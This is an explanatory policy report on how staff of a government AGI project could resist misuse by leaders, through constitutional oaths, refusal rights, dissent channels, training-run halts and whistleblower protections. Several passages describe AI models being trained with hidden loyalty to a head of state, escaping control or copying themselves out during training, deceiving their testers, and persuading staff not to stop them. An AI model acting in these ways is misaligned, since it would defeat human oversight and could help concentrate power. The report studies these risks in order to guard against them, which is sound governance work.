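# Oaths, Refusal Rights and Whistleblower Channels for the Staff of State AGI Projects

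## What is a state AGI project, and how can its staff check its leaders?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do. Researchers disagree about exactly where the line falls. The more specific threshold that matters here comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report deals with systems that surpass top human experts at the skills needed to take over a country, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

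In a state AGI project, a government owns, runs or directs a programme to build AGI, even if companies under contract supply most of the staff. The project's leaders, whether they are its directors, ministers or the head of state, would control systems that could help them gain or keep power. Misuse here means that leaders use the project's AI for unlawful or personal ends, above all to gain or keep power.

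The project depends on its staff to do the work, however, and they could resist its leaders. Three measures might help them. Staff could swear an oath to the constitution, so that they owe their loyalty to it rather than to the project's leader. The law could give them a refusal right, which protects a person from punishment for refusing an unlawful order. It could also provide for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing that an employer may not punish, as long as the law covers both what the report contains and who receives it.

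### From contracts to nationalisation

Two calls in 2024 brought the idea of a state AGI project to wide attention in the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of AGI development within a few years, and argued that it should. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. As of late 2026, the government has not publicly launched such a project. It has looser arrangements with AI companies, which vary considerably in how much control they give the state.

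Testing gives the state the least control. CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, has voluntary agreements with the major developers to check their models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Early access gives the state a little more. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, requires agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, after a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers need not take part, and the order gives officials no power to require a licence.

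A government can also buy access to a model under a contract that sets what it may do with the model. Or it can partner with companies, as the US government has in the Genesis Mission. Trump set up the mission in November 2025 with an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), that compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, is to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into one platform, and use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools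 and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia.

Genesis resembles a state AGI project in form, since a government department directs it and companies do much of the work, but its purpose is different. Although the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses grand language, the projects it lists include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators. These apply AI to science, and none is an attempt to build AGI.

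Genesis still matters as a template because a government would probably design an AGI project in response to a crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that a crisis favours existing templates and plans. The Genesis order has detailed provisions on vetting the platform's users but none on what they should do if they see it misused, and the required annual report goes to the president. General whistleblower law would still apply to many of these users, but a more dangerous project modelled on the order would have the same gap.

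Governments can also compel companies instead of partnering with them. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and officials threatened to use it against an AI company in February 2026. The most extreme option is full nationalisation, in which the government takes over the laboratories and becomes the employer, directly or through a contractor. A state AGI project exists once the government directs the building of AGI, rather than inspecting or buying what a company has chosen to build, so a partnership like Genesis could become one without any company changing hands.

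### The check in three steps

Forethought points out in its report on coups that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. Each of these people can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through a society. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks, according to its later piece on government use of AI, that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

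Suppose the director of an AGI project wants the next model to obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal. Engineers have to write the training examples, run the training and test the result. They can act as a check only if at least one of them notices what the training is meant to do. Secret projects deliberately limit what staff know. Under compartmentalisation, each person knows only what their own task requires, so the engineer who writes the examples may never learn which system the examples are for.

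Misuse may also look ordinary at first. In one scenario from Forethought, a laboratory trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management persuades everyone that these would hurt productivity. Nobody has broken the law at this point, but the system will comply if someone later tells it to build a hidden loyalty into its successor.

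An engineer who has noticed something wrong can withhold their work, by refusing outright or by going slowly. How much this achieves depends on their leverage, meaning how hard it would be for the project to do without them. One refusal in a team of fifty may take the director an afternoon to work around, while a joint refusal by the only three people who understand the training run could delay the project by months. AI researchers currently have fairly strong leverage, and Forethought cites their salaries as evidence of their bargaining power. Their position would weaken as AI systems took over the engineering.

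The last step is to tell someone who is allowed to hear the secret, has the authority to act on it, and does not owe their job to the leader in question. In the United States the obvious candidates are committees of Congress and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies who report to both the agency's head and Congress. There is good reason to think that telling the right person would work. Forethought argues that takeovers typically need secrecy because too many people would object if they knew. But it concedes in the same piece that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military and intelligence work, so a report may reach someone who cannot verify it.

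These steps are much weaker apart than together. If an engineer refuses a task and tells nobody, the director gives it to another engineer, who may never hear of the first refusal. If the engineer reports the task but keeps working on it, the model may be finished before an investigator reads the report.

| Step | What it requires | Protection that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice misuse | Knowledge of what the work is for | Oath to the constitution, as a standard to judge by |
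| Withhold work | Leverage over the project | Refusal right |
| Tell someone with power to act | A recipient who is cleared, able and independent | Protected disclosure to a legislature or inspector general |

The match in the first row is only approximate. An oath might help engineers recognise an instruction as wrong and make them more determined to refuse or report it, but they cannot learn from it what a colleague in the next compartment is building. None of the three protections provides that knowledge, which is a serious gap because the other two steps depend on it.

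One can also object in principle to giving staff this role, because voters did not choose them. If any engineer could halt any policy, a small technical workforce with its own politics would have a veto over elected leaders. Proponents can answer that a refusal right covers only unlawful orders, and that a report only passes the decision to a legislature or watchdog with its own mandate. This seems right, but it means staff can't use a refusal right against lawful orders, and leaders can do a great deal of damage within the law, especially where the law predates the technology.

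### Four kinds of worker

The staff of a state AGI project would probably come from four groups, whose rights to refuse and to report differ even when they share an office.

| Worker | Likely role in the project | What refusing involves | What complicates reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | Management, contracting, testing, some research | They can resign, or decline a task and risk discipline or dismissal | Fairly broad protection in ordinary matters, narrower once the information is secret |
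| Military personnel | Cyber operations, site security, fitting models into weapons | They cannot simply resign, and disobeying a lawful order is a crime | They have routes outside the chain of command, but their superiors control their daily lives and careers |
| Intelligence staff | Counter-intelligence, use of models on secret data | They can resign, but other employers in the field will want the same clearance | Almost everything they know is secret, so the law allows them few recipients |
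| Employees of contractors or companies | Most of the research and engineering | They can resign, and their employer may back them or dismiss them | Protection depends on the contract and the agency, and the employer may fear losing the work |

The last group could well be the largest. Contractors already operate most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Wilkinson notes that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profit organisations among the participants in the department's first 278 team awards under Genesis. If the government nationalised an AI company, its engineers might keep the same desks and tasks but move to a different row of the table, with different rights.

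Staff in all four groups would need a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The government grants clearances and can withdraw them, even from people it does not employ. An official could therefore retaliate against an engineer, meaning punish them for a refusal or a report, by withdrawing their clearance, which would end their part in the project as surely as dismissal.

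### When a company refuses

So far the check has consisted of individuals. While AI companies remain private, the company itself could also refuse. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how effective such a refusal is in a dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic had supplied the department with a special version of Claude since March 2025. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all except those two. At a meeting on 24 February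 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

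Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, with different results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about the limits it sets on its product, and keeps to them, does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers. Anthropic has asked the full court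 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it.

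A company can therefore refuse a government, and it has resources for doing so that no engineer has. Anthropic could publish its reasons and pay for two lawsuits. It also had allies who did not work for the government. The court records collected in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include a supporting brief from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities.

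The refusal was weaker at the other two steps. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its restrictions were only written promises, and if the department had broken them, the company might never have known. Anthropic also had limited leverage. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Lin's ruling does not require the department to return to Anthropic.

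It is also fair to ask whether a company should have this power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military decisions, and a private firm, like its engineers, has no electoral mandate. Forethought counts company executives among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. But a government and a company that can each obstruct the other are harder to capture than either alone, which is one reason Forethought's report advises against a single centralised project unless other risks make one necessary.

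Nationalisation would remove this buffer. There would be no contract to negotiate and no separate firm to go to court, so staff would have to object individually. Their right to refuse unlawful orders would not cover everything a firm can object to. The department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic argued in part that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. An engineer in a state laboratory who shared that worry might have no right to refuse, because the order could be lawful.

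## What have proposals for a national AGI project offered their staff?

After the calls for a national project in 2024, several groups of researchers proposed ways to run or stop one. Their proposals mostly covered security, governance and the control of AI systems, but each also included some way for staff to object or report concerns.

These measures guard against accidents, such as a model escaping its operators' control during training, and against misuse by the project's leaders. No director wants a model to escape, so for accidents it may be enough for an engineer's warning to reach the director quickly, before a manager can bury it. A channel that ends with the leadership doesn't guard against misuse by leaders, because the warning would go to the people misusing the model.

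### Contesting a decision inside the project

The most detailed plan, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), deals mainly with accidents. It proposes seven safety features in case the US government creates such a project, but takes no position on whether the government should. It explicitly excludes the risk that the project would concentrate power, although one of the features is a division that would plan for crises, including an internal power grab.

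Technical staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any government official could write a CRITIC message, and an AGI project would have to let contractors do so too. These measures would help if a model had started to copy itself outside the project, but not if staff needed to report the president's own conduct.

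Staff may also disagree with leaders over questions that no test result can settle, such as whether a safety method is good enough to rely on. For these disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel, an internal procedure for formally contesting decisions. Several US agencies have one, but what leaders must do in response varies. A reporting channel ensures that leaders hear the objection but places little obligation on them to respond. A resolution channel requires the agency to examine the disagreement and try to settle it. Agencies tend to use resolution channels for technical disputes, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one for an AGI project because its most important disputes would probably be about unsafe model development.

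The template is a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". A three-person panel reviews it, ideally made up of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In an AGI project, members of the internal audit team could sit on these panels. Employees could appeal if they lost, and those who feared retaliation could stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them.

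The NRC's own rules are less generous than this outline suggests. Under the programme's directive (NRC 2023), employees first discuss the matter with their supervisor. If that fails, they file a form. A programme manager then checks that the objection qualifies and assigns it to a senior manager, usually the head of an office or region. The employee has a say in who sits on the panel that studies the question and makes recommendations, but the senior manager decides. Appeals go to the agency's executive director or to the commissioners. The surrogate is also a manager, or the person who runs the programme.

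Panels do sometimes find against their own agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a case that began in 2017, when NRC inspectors reported five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. An employee objected, and a three-person panel concluded that the agency's actions were not justified. This is encouraging, but the dispute was over an inspection report, in which the agency's leaders presumably had little personal stake. A panel would need much more courage to tell a director to stop building a loyal model, and the director could reject its advice.

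The process is also slow. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in all, and senior officials could extend both. An AGI project might train a model in that time and use it to build the next one. In March 2026 the NRC revised the programme to shorten each case, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Congress had told the agency to keep a dissent's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety, and an executive order had demanded more efficiency. An official told Nuclear News that many of the disagreements were "not all that safety significant". That may well be true of reactor licensing, but a government racing to build AGI would be under much more pressure to hurry, and its officials could come to see every dissent this way.

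At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff can file a differing professional opinion only about a position the agency has already adopted, and they use a separate process to disagree with a draft, according to a 2020 NRC overview. An AGI project would need both processes, since changing a training plan is easier than abandoning a model that has already cost billions of dollars.

Two provisions of the NRC directive matter most for misuse. The first requires employees to carry out the final decision on their objection even if they still disagree, which is nearly the opposite of a refusal right. Under that rule, engineers who unsuccessfully objected to training a model to obey the head of state would have to help train it. A law against the order itself might still protect them, but the dissent channel would not. The second provision states that using the channel does not affect an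 employee's separate right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress. An AGI project that copied the panel and the surrogate but not this clause would omit the provision its staff would most need against their own leaders.

### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run without having to persuade anyone first if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger.

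A request to halt training would go to a designated contact, and no one else would be needed to carry it out. More senior staff would take turns as the contact and would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The staff who called the halt would then have to justify it. They might have to send the compliance and risk teams a report within an hour, and if the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether training resumed.

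Other industries offer precedents. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and airlines train junior crew to speak up when a captain is making a mistake. These are good arguments for letting junior people interrupt their seniors, but they come from workplaces where everyone wants to avoid accidents. A Toyota manager may resent a false alarm, but doesn't want the cars to be faulty.

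A spy, or an employee who opposes the whole project, could use the power to pause work to sabotage it. To address this risk, Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker alternative, in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. That review might still come too late if a dangerous model could escape control quickly, and some researchers think an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human level within hours or even minutes. Because nobody can rule this out in advance, Hastings-Woodhouse regards giving all staff immediate authority to pause as the most cautious policy, with senior approval required for any pause of more than an hour to limit sabotage.

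This is a reasonable answer for a single halt, because an hour's delay does a large project little harm, while a runaway model could destroy it. It is weaker against a saboteur who calls a halt every day, or several who take turns, because the rule limits the length of each pause but not the number. The project could suspend the halting power of anyone who abused it, but managers would then have to judge which halts were abusive, and a manager who wanted to silence an honest engineer could call that engineer's halts abusive.

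Staff who used a halt to resist misuse would gain an hour, and perhaps the attention of people who would otherwise never have heard of the run. After that, the outcome would depend on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority, and suggests choosing its members much like NRC commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Such a board might well resist a project director. However, its remit would cover technical safety as far as possible and exclude decisions about how to use AI for strategic purposes, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. A model that reliably obeys the head of state, and does nothing its trainers did not intend, could pass a review of technical safety, so the board might have no grounds to keep the run stopped.

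### Getting a report past the leadership

Staff who report misuse by a project's leaders need a recipient those leaders don't control. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to providing one, suggesting that the internal audit team could take the form of a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary inspectors general would lack the technical expertise. But inspectors general also take disclosures from whistleblowers, so if the same office supplied the dissent panels, staff objections would almost automatically reach someone other than the project's managers.

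Hastings-Woodhouse also wants Congress to amend whistleblower statutes to make sure they protect people who use a dissent channel, which is currently unclear. The law for contractors' staff protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a standard that is hard to meet when experts disagree about an AI system's risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone with a "reasonable belief" that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. For example, an engineer who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a model is deceiving its testers could reasonably believe that a report would reduce the risk, even if they could hardly prove a specific danger.

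The lower standard helps less when an engineer finds that the director is using the model to collect damaging information on a senator, because that danger is clear and may not amount to a catastrophe, at least not yet. Staff would have to rely on other parts of the law.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses much more on leaders than on staff. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and they interviewed over a hundred specialists, including researchers at the leading laboratories. They warn that even a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and they want checks from the start to stop those in charge from using the technology for personal or ideological reasons.

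One proposal concludes from interviews that information about the laboratories does not reach the government intact. Officials hear from policy teams and executives, who choose what to pass on, and one former researcher said that laboratories try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. The proposal would therefore have the project's oversight team talk to researchers "directly and constantly". Researchers would have a duty to report problems. They would also have whistleblower protections, including when they disagree with what their executives have told the project's leadership about whether a model can be controlled.

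Direct contact with overseers may be the most valuable of these ideas. Researchers who meet an overseer every week can raise a concern without standing out by requesting a meeting. Direct contact also makes misuse easier to notice, because an overseer who spoke to both the people who wrote the training examples and the training team could put together what each group knew. None of the other proposals for staff does as much to counter compartmentalisation.

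A duty to report would also change an engineer's incentives. Colleagues and managers may see a voluntary report as disloyal, but it is harder to blame someone for doing what the rules require, and staying silent would carry its own risk. Harris and Harris do not specify who would receive these reports. If the reports went to the project's management, the duty could backfire by giving leaders a list of everyone who had noticed a problem.

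Harris and Harris's chapter on personnel security, however, proposes measures that could be used against staff who report their leaders. To keep Chinese spies out, they want intense vetting and continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, including inspections of personal phones and laptops. They also suggest an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss people on the basis of background checks without facing lawsuits for wrongful termination. These measures have a sensible purpose, since the model's weights would be worth stealing. But an official who could read engineers' messages would know who had been talking to the oversight team, and could use a background check as a pretext to remove them. Anyone who adopts these measures would need to keep the people who run the monitoring separate from the leaders whom staff might report. Harris and Harris recognise that security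 and oversight conflict in general, but they don't resolve this particular conflict.

Forethought is mainly concerned with misuse by leaders, but its report on coups gives whistleblowers a secondary role. It wants governments to provide secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation "as a failsafe measure", for cases where other forms of transparency fail. It relies mainly on routine disclosure. AI projects would tell a significant number of their own employees, along with officials, legislators from all major parties and outside auditors, what their systems can do and who is using them for what. This makes sense, because a project that routinely shares such information doesn't depend on one brave person. It would also give staff some of the knowledge they need to recognise misuse. For military research, a footnote adds that projects should ideally involve enough people for whistleblowers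 to reliably notice a planned coup and alert outsiders.

Forethought lists four requirements for a centralised government project: as little centralisation as possible, oversight by several governmental bodies, formal rules on how AI can be used, and checks and balances among senior officials. Whistleblowing is not on the list, but the report's earlier recommendations cover it, and Forethought says just before the list that the project should adopt those too. However, people who design a project in a hurry are more likely to adopt a short list than the recommendations in the ten pages before it.

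The same separation appears in Forethought's later policy agenda, which calls for whistleblower reform in national security, "especially allowing whistleblowers to talk to Congress". This is the most direct response to misuse in any of the proposals, because Congress does not answer to the project's leaders or to the president. Some staff can already reach Congress by certain routes, though the rules are complicated. The agenda separately asks for someone to write a template for a government AI project that distributes power carefully. Its examples of what the template should contain include governance boards, external audits and clauses that end the project's powers after a set time, but no protections for staff. If Congress created the project before passing the reform, staff would have to rely on the existing law.

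The widest protections come from researchers who would rather prevent such a project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty relies partly on project staff to expose violations, because governments might secretly run projects at military sites that foreign intelligence cannot see into.

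Article X covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, and extends to their families and close associates. They would need to provide credible information in good faith about an actual or planned violation of the treaty, or about another activity with a serious risk of human extinction. Governments could not dismiss, blacklist, prosecute or imprison them for it, or cancel their visas. Non-disclosure agreements that forbade the report would be void. Informants could report anonymously to an international technical body, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues included these terms because they found no equivalent in nuclear weapons treaties, under which informants depend on whatever protection their own country provides. They also considered paying informants, but note that people may see this as paying citizens to defect.

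A leader who has gained control of the state can ignore its whistleblower laws. The American proposals avoid this problem, and asylum is a serious answer to it. But other articles of the draft weaken that protection. The technical body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so an American who exposed a secret American project would be informing the government that runs it, and China as well. The body would have to keep the informant's name confidential unless disclosure was strictly necessary, but in a small team the content of a report may be enough to identify its author. Inspections of suspected sites also require consensus on a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own project. And the treaty is about building AI, so a leader who used an existing, permitted model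 to spy on opponents would probably not violate it.

### Oaths and refusals

Reporting gets far more attention in these proposals than refusal, and oaths get none. There is no oath among the seven safety features Hastings-Woodhouse lists, in Forethought's main recommendations, or in the draft treaty's whistleblower article. Harris and Harris raise the related question of what culture the project's team should have, but leave it open.

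The proposals also contain no right to refuse unlawful orders, though two come close. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the 1980 Supreme Court case *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*, which established that workers can refuse a task without punishment if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a right would let an individual contractor decline their own duties but would not stop the project. The right also covers only physical danger, which an engineer does not face when training a model to be loyal to one person.

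Forethought's agenda suggests that researchers could refuse together without waiting for the law. Employees of AI companies would form a coalition, set red lines for certain uses of their technology and back them with boycotts. Forethought takes inspiration from the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project contributors founded in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. To avoid trouble with competition law, each researcher would make an individual pledge. Acting together would give researchers more leverage than refusing separately, but the pledges would be voluntary and would depend on researchers being able to change employers. They would be hardest to keep after nationalisation, when the government might be the only employer.

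The table compares the four sets of proposals, including what each would do as AI systems take over the project's work.

| Proposal | Oath | Refusal | Internal dissent | Outside reporting | Automation | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | None | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but has no right to refuse unlawful orders | Panel, surrogate and appeal | Broader whistleblower law, and possibly a special inspector general | Board limits what AI systems may do in research | Accidents |
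| Harris and Harris | None | None | Protection for researchers who contradict their executives | Direct contact with overseers, whistleblower protections and a duty to report | Nobody uses a highly persuasive model alone | Theft, accidents and misuse by leaders |
| Forethought | None | Voluntary pledges and boycotts, with no legal right | Employees keep influence over development | Secure channels, and access to Congress for national security staff | Employees keep that influence even when AI could replace them | Misuse by leaders |
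| Scher and colleagues | None | None | None | International body, with asylum for informants | Halt development before AI can automate AI research | Treaty violations and human extinction |

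## Does an oath to the constitution change what people do?

None of these proposals includes an oath, but some of a state AGI project's staff would already have sworn one. Article VI of the US Constitution requires legislators, judges and executive officials to swear to support it. Federal News Network's *I do solemnly swear* (2021) explains that the Constitution does not prescribe the wording, so Congress wrote it into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2024), everyone with an office in the civil service or the uniformed services, except the president, promises to "support and defend the Constitution of the United States" against all enemies and to bear it "true faith and allegiance". The U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers* contains the same words.

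Officers do not promise in this oath to obey anyone, though they have a legal duty to obey lawful orders. Enlisted personnel make the same promise to the Constitution, but they also swear to obey the orders of the president and of their officers, in line with regulations and military law. That qualification keeps the promise of obedience within the law, but a soldier whose president defied the Constitution would still have made promises to both.

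Employees of contractors generally take no oath. To get a security clearance they sign an agreement not to disclose secrets, and that may be the most solemn promise they make for the job. In a project staffed mostly by contractors, the official who approves a training run would have sworn to defend the Constitution, but the engineers who carry it out would not.

### Constitutions, leaders and parties

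Germany shows how quickly a government can change what its staff swear to. From 1919, soldiers of the Weimar Republic swore loyalty to the constitution and promised to obey the president and their superiors. In December 1933, ten months after Hitler became chancellor, a new oath left out the constitution, and soldiers promised instead to serve their people and fatherland. On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, had the army swear "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name. The law prescribing this oath was passed only on 20 August, and it also made civil servants swear loyalty and obedience to Hitler.

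Blomberg hoped that a personal oath would tie Hitler to the army, but Ian Kershaw concludes in *Hitler 1889–1936: Hubris* (1998) that it bound the army to Hitler. William Shirer, in *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich* (1960), thought the oath troubled the consciences of senior officers who later believed that Hitler was ruining Germany, and that it let many more disclaim responsibility for crimes they committed on orders. Some of the officers in the 1944 plot against Hitler wanted to kill him rather than arrest him, partly because their colleagues would feel bound by the oath while he lived. After the bomb failed to kill him, Hitler spoke by telephone to Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off Berlin's government quarter on the plotters' orders. Remer then turned his troops against the plotters.

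It is hard to tell how much of this obedience came from the oath. Officers also obeyed out of fear, ambition and agreement with Hitler's aims, and after 1945 the oath was the most respectable reason to give. But even if the oath was an excuse, it could still have changed officers' behaviour by making obedience easier to live with.

Since 1956, the Federal Republic's professional soldiers have sworn to serve it loyally and to defend the rights and freedom of the German people. Its civil servants swear to uphold the constitution and all other laws, and neither oath names a leader.

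An oath to a constitution can check power only as far as the constitution does. In China, state officials have since 2016 sworn allegiance to the constitution when they take office, and promised to accept the people's supervision. Most senior officials have also taken the Communist Party's admission oath, which commits them to carry out the Party's decisions, guard its secrets and never betray it. The two oaths could conflict, at least on paper. But the constitutional oath would give little help to an official who thought the Party was violating the constitution, because a 2018 amendment wrote the Party's leadership into the constitution's first article.

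| Who swears | Object of loyalty | Promise of obedience |
|---|---|---|
| US civil servants and officers | Constitution | None |
| US enlisted personnel | Constitution | To the president and officers, within military law |
| Employees of US contractors | Generally no oath | None, but cleared staff sign a secrecy agreement |
| German soldiers, 1919 | Constitution | To the president and superiors |
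| German soldiers, August 1934 | Adolf Hitler | To Hitler, unconditionally |
| German professional soldiers, since 1956 | Federal Republic, and the people's rights and freedom | None |
| Chinese state officials | Constitution, country and people | None |
| Chinese Communist Party members | The Party | To the Party's decisions and discipline |

An oath to a person is not always dangerous. British soldiers swear allegiance to the monarch by name and promise to obey the monarch's orders, but the monarch doesn't govern. Naming an AGI project's director or a head of state who governs would be much riskier.

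### Does swearing change the person who swears?

An oath to the constitution could restrain a project's leaders in three ways. It could make the people who swear it more willing to refuse. It could give colleagues a standard they know they share, which would help them act together. And it could give someone who refuses a justification that the public accepts.

Most of the evidence about how oaths affect individuals comes from experiments on honesty. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) reports the largest, in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a tax game online. Participants earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers, then reported their own earnings. The Red Cross received 35% of the amount they reported, so an average earner could keep about 17 pence more by reporting nothing. Most participants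 first saw one of 21 honesty oaths, chosen at random, and a control group of 953 saw none.

People who saw no oath reported 82.3% of their earnings on average, and those who saw one reported 86.2%. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. The most effective raised the figure to 89.7% and cut the share of people who cheated from 31.3% to 18.5%. It was a promise to be honest about a specific act, "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden did almost as well. Swearing "upon my honor" had no clear effect, and neither did a promise to earn the trust of fellow citizens.

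The experiment showed more clearly that oaths work than which oaths work best. None of the 20 more elaborate oaths beat a plain promise of honesty once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, the pattern favours specific wording. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, contrasts a promise to report one's income correctly with a promise to accept "the principles of ethical conduct". A promise to support and defend the Constitution is much closer to the second.

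Timing may matter too. People who took the oath just before they reported their income declared 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task, which lasted at most two minutes. Zickfeld and colleagues consider this difference too small to be important, but they say nobody knows how long the effect of an oath lasts. That matters here because an engineer might face an unlawful order five years after being sworn in.

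The Netherlands offers evidence over that sort of period. Since 2015, everyone who works at a Dutch bank has had to swear to act with integrity and put customers' interests at the centre of their decisions. About five years later, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent 51 trained actors to 201 branches, posing as customers who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car although they had €12,000 in savings. Using the savings would have been cheaper, but 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. That share was only 29.9% when the customer first asked what the bankers' oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its customers, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect.

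This is encouraging, but the study tested a reminder of the oath rather than the oath itself, because it had no unsworn advisers for comparison. Advisers may also have worried that a customer who knew about the oath was more likely to complain. For an AGI project, the most worrying figure is the 46.3%, because those advisers had all sworn to put customers first and nearly half still pushed the product that suited the bank.

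Whether people keep an oath also depends on what they think it protects. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath to tell the truth reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. It reduced selfish lies much more than lies that benefited both the liar and the recipient. A leader who wanted staff to break the rules would probably tell them that doing so would make everyone safer, and this result suggests that an oath is weakest against that sort of appeal.

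Another set of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found a small effect from committing to a moral norm and none from committing to another individual. This doesn't establish that oaths to constitutions work and oaths to leaders don't, because a leader with an army behind him, as in the case of the German officers, differs from an individual in an experiment. One of the studies also found that the oath increased dishonesty, which may have been a reaction against having to swear.

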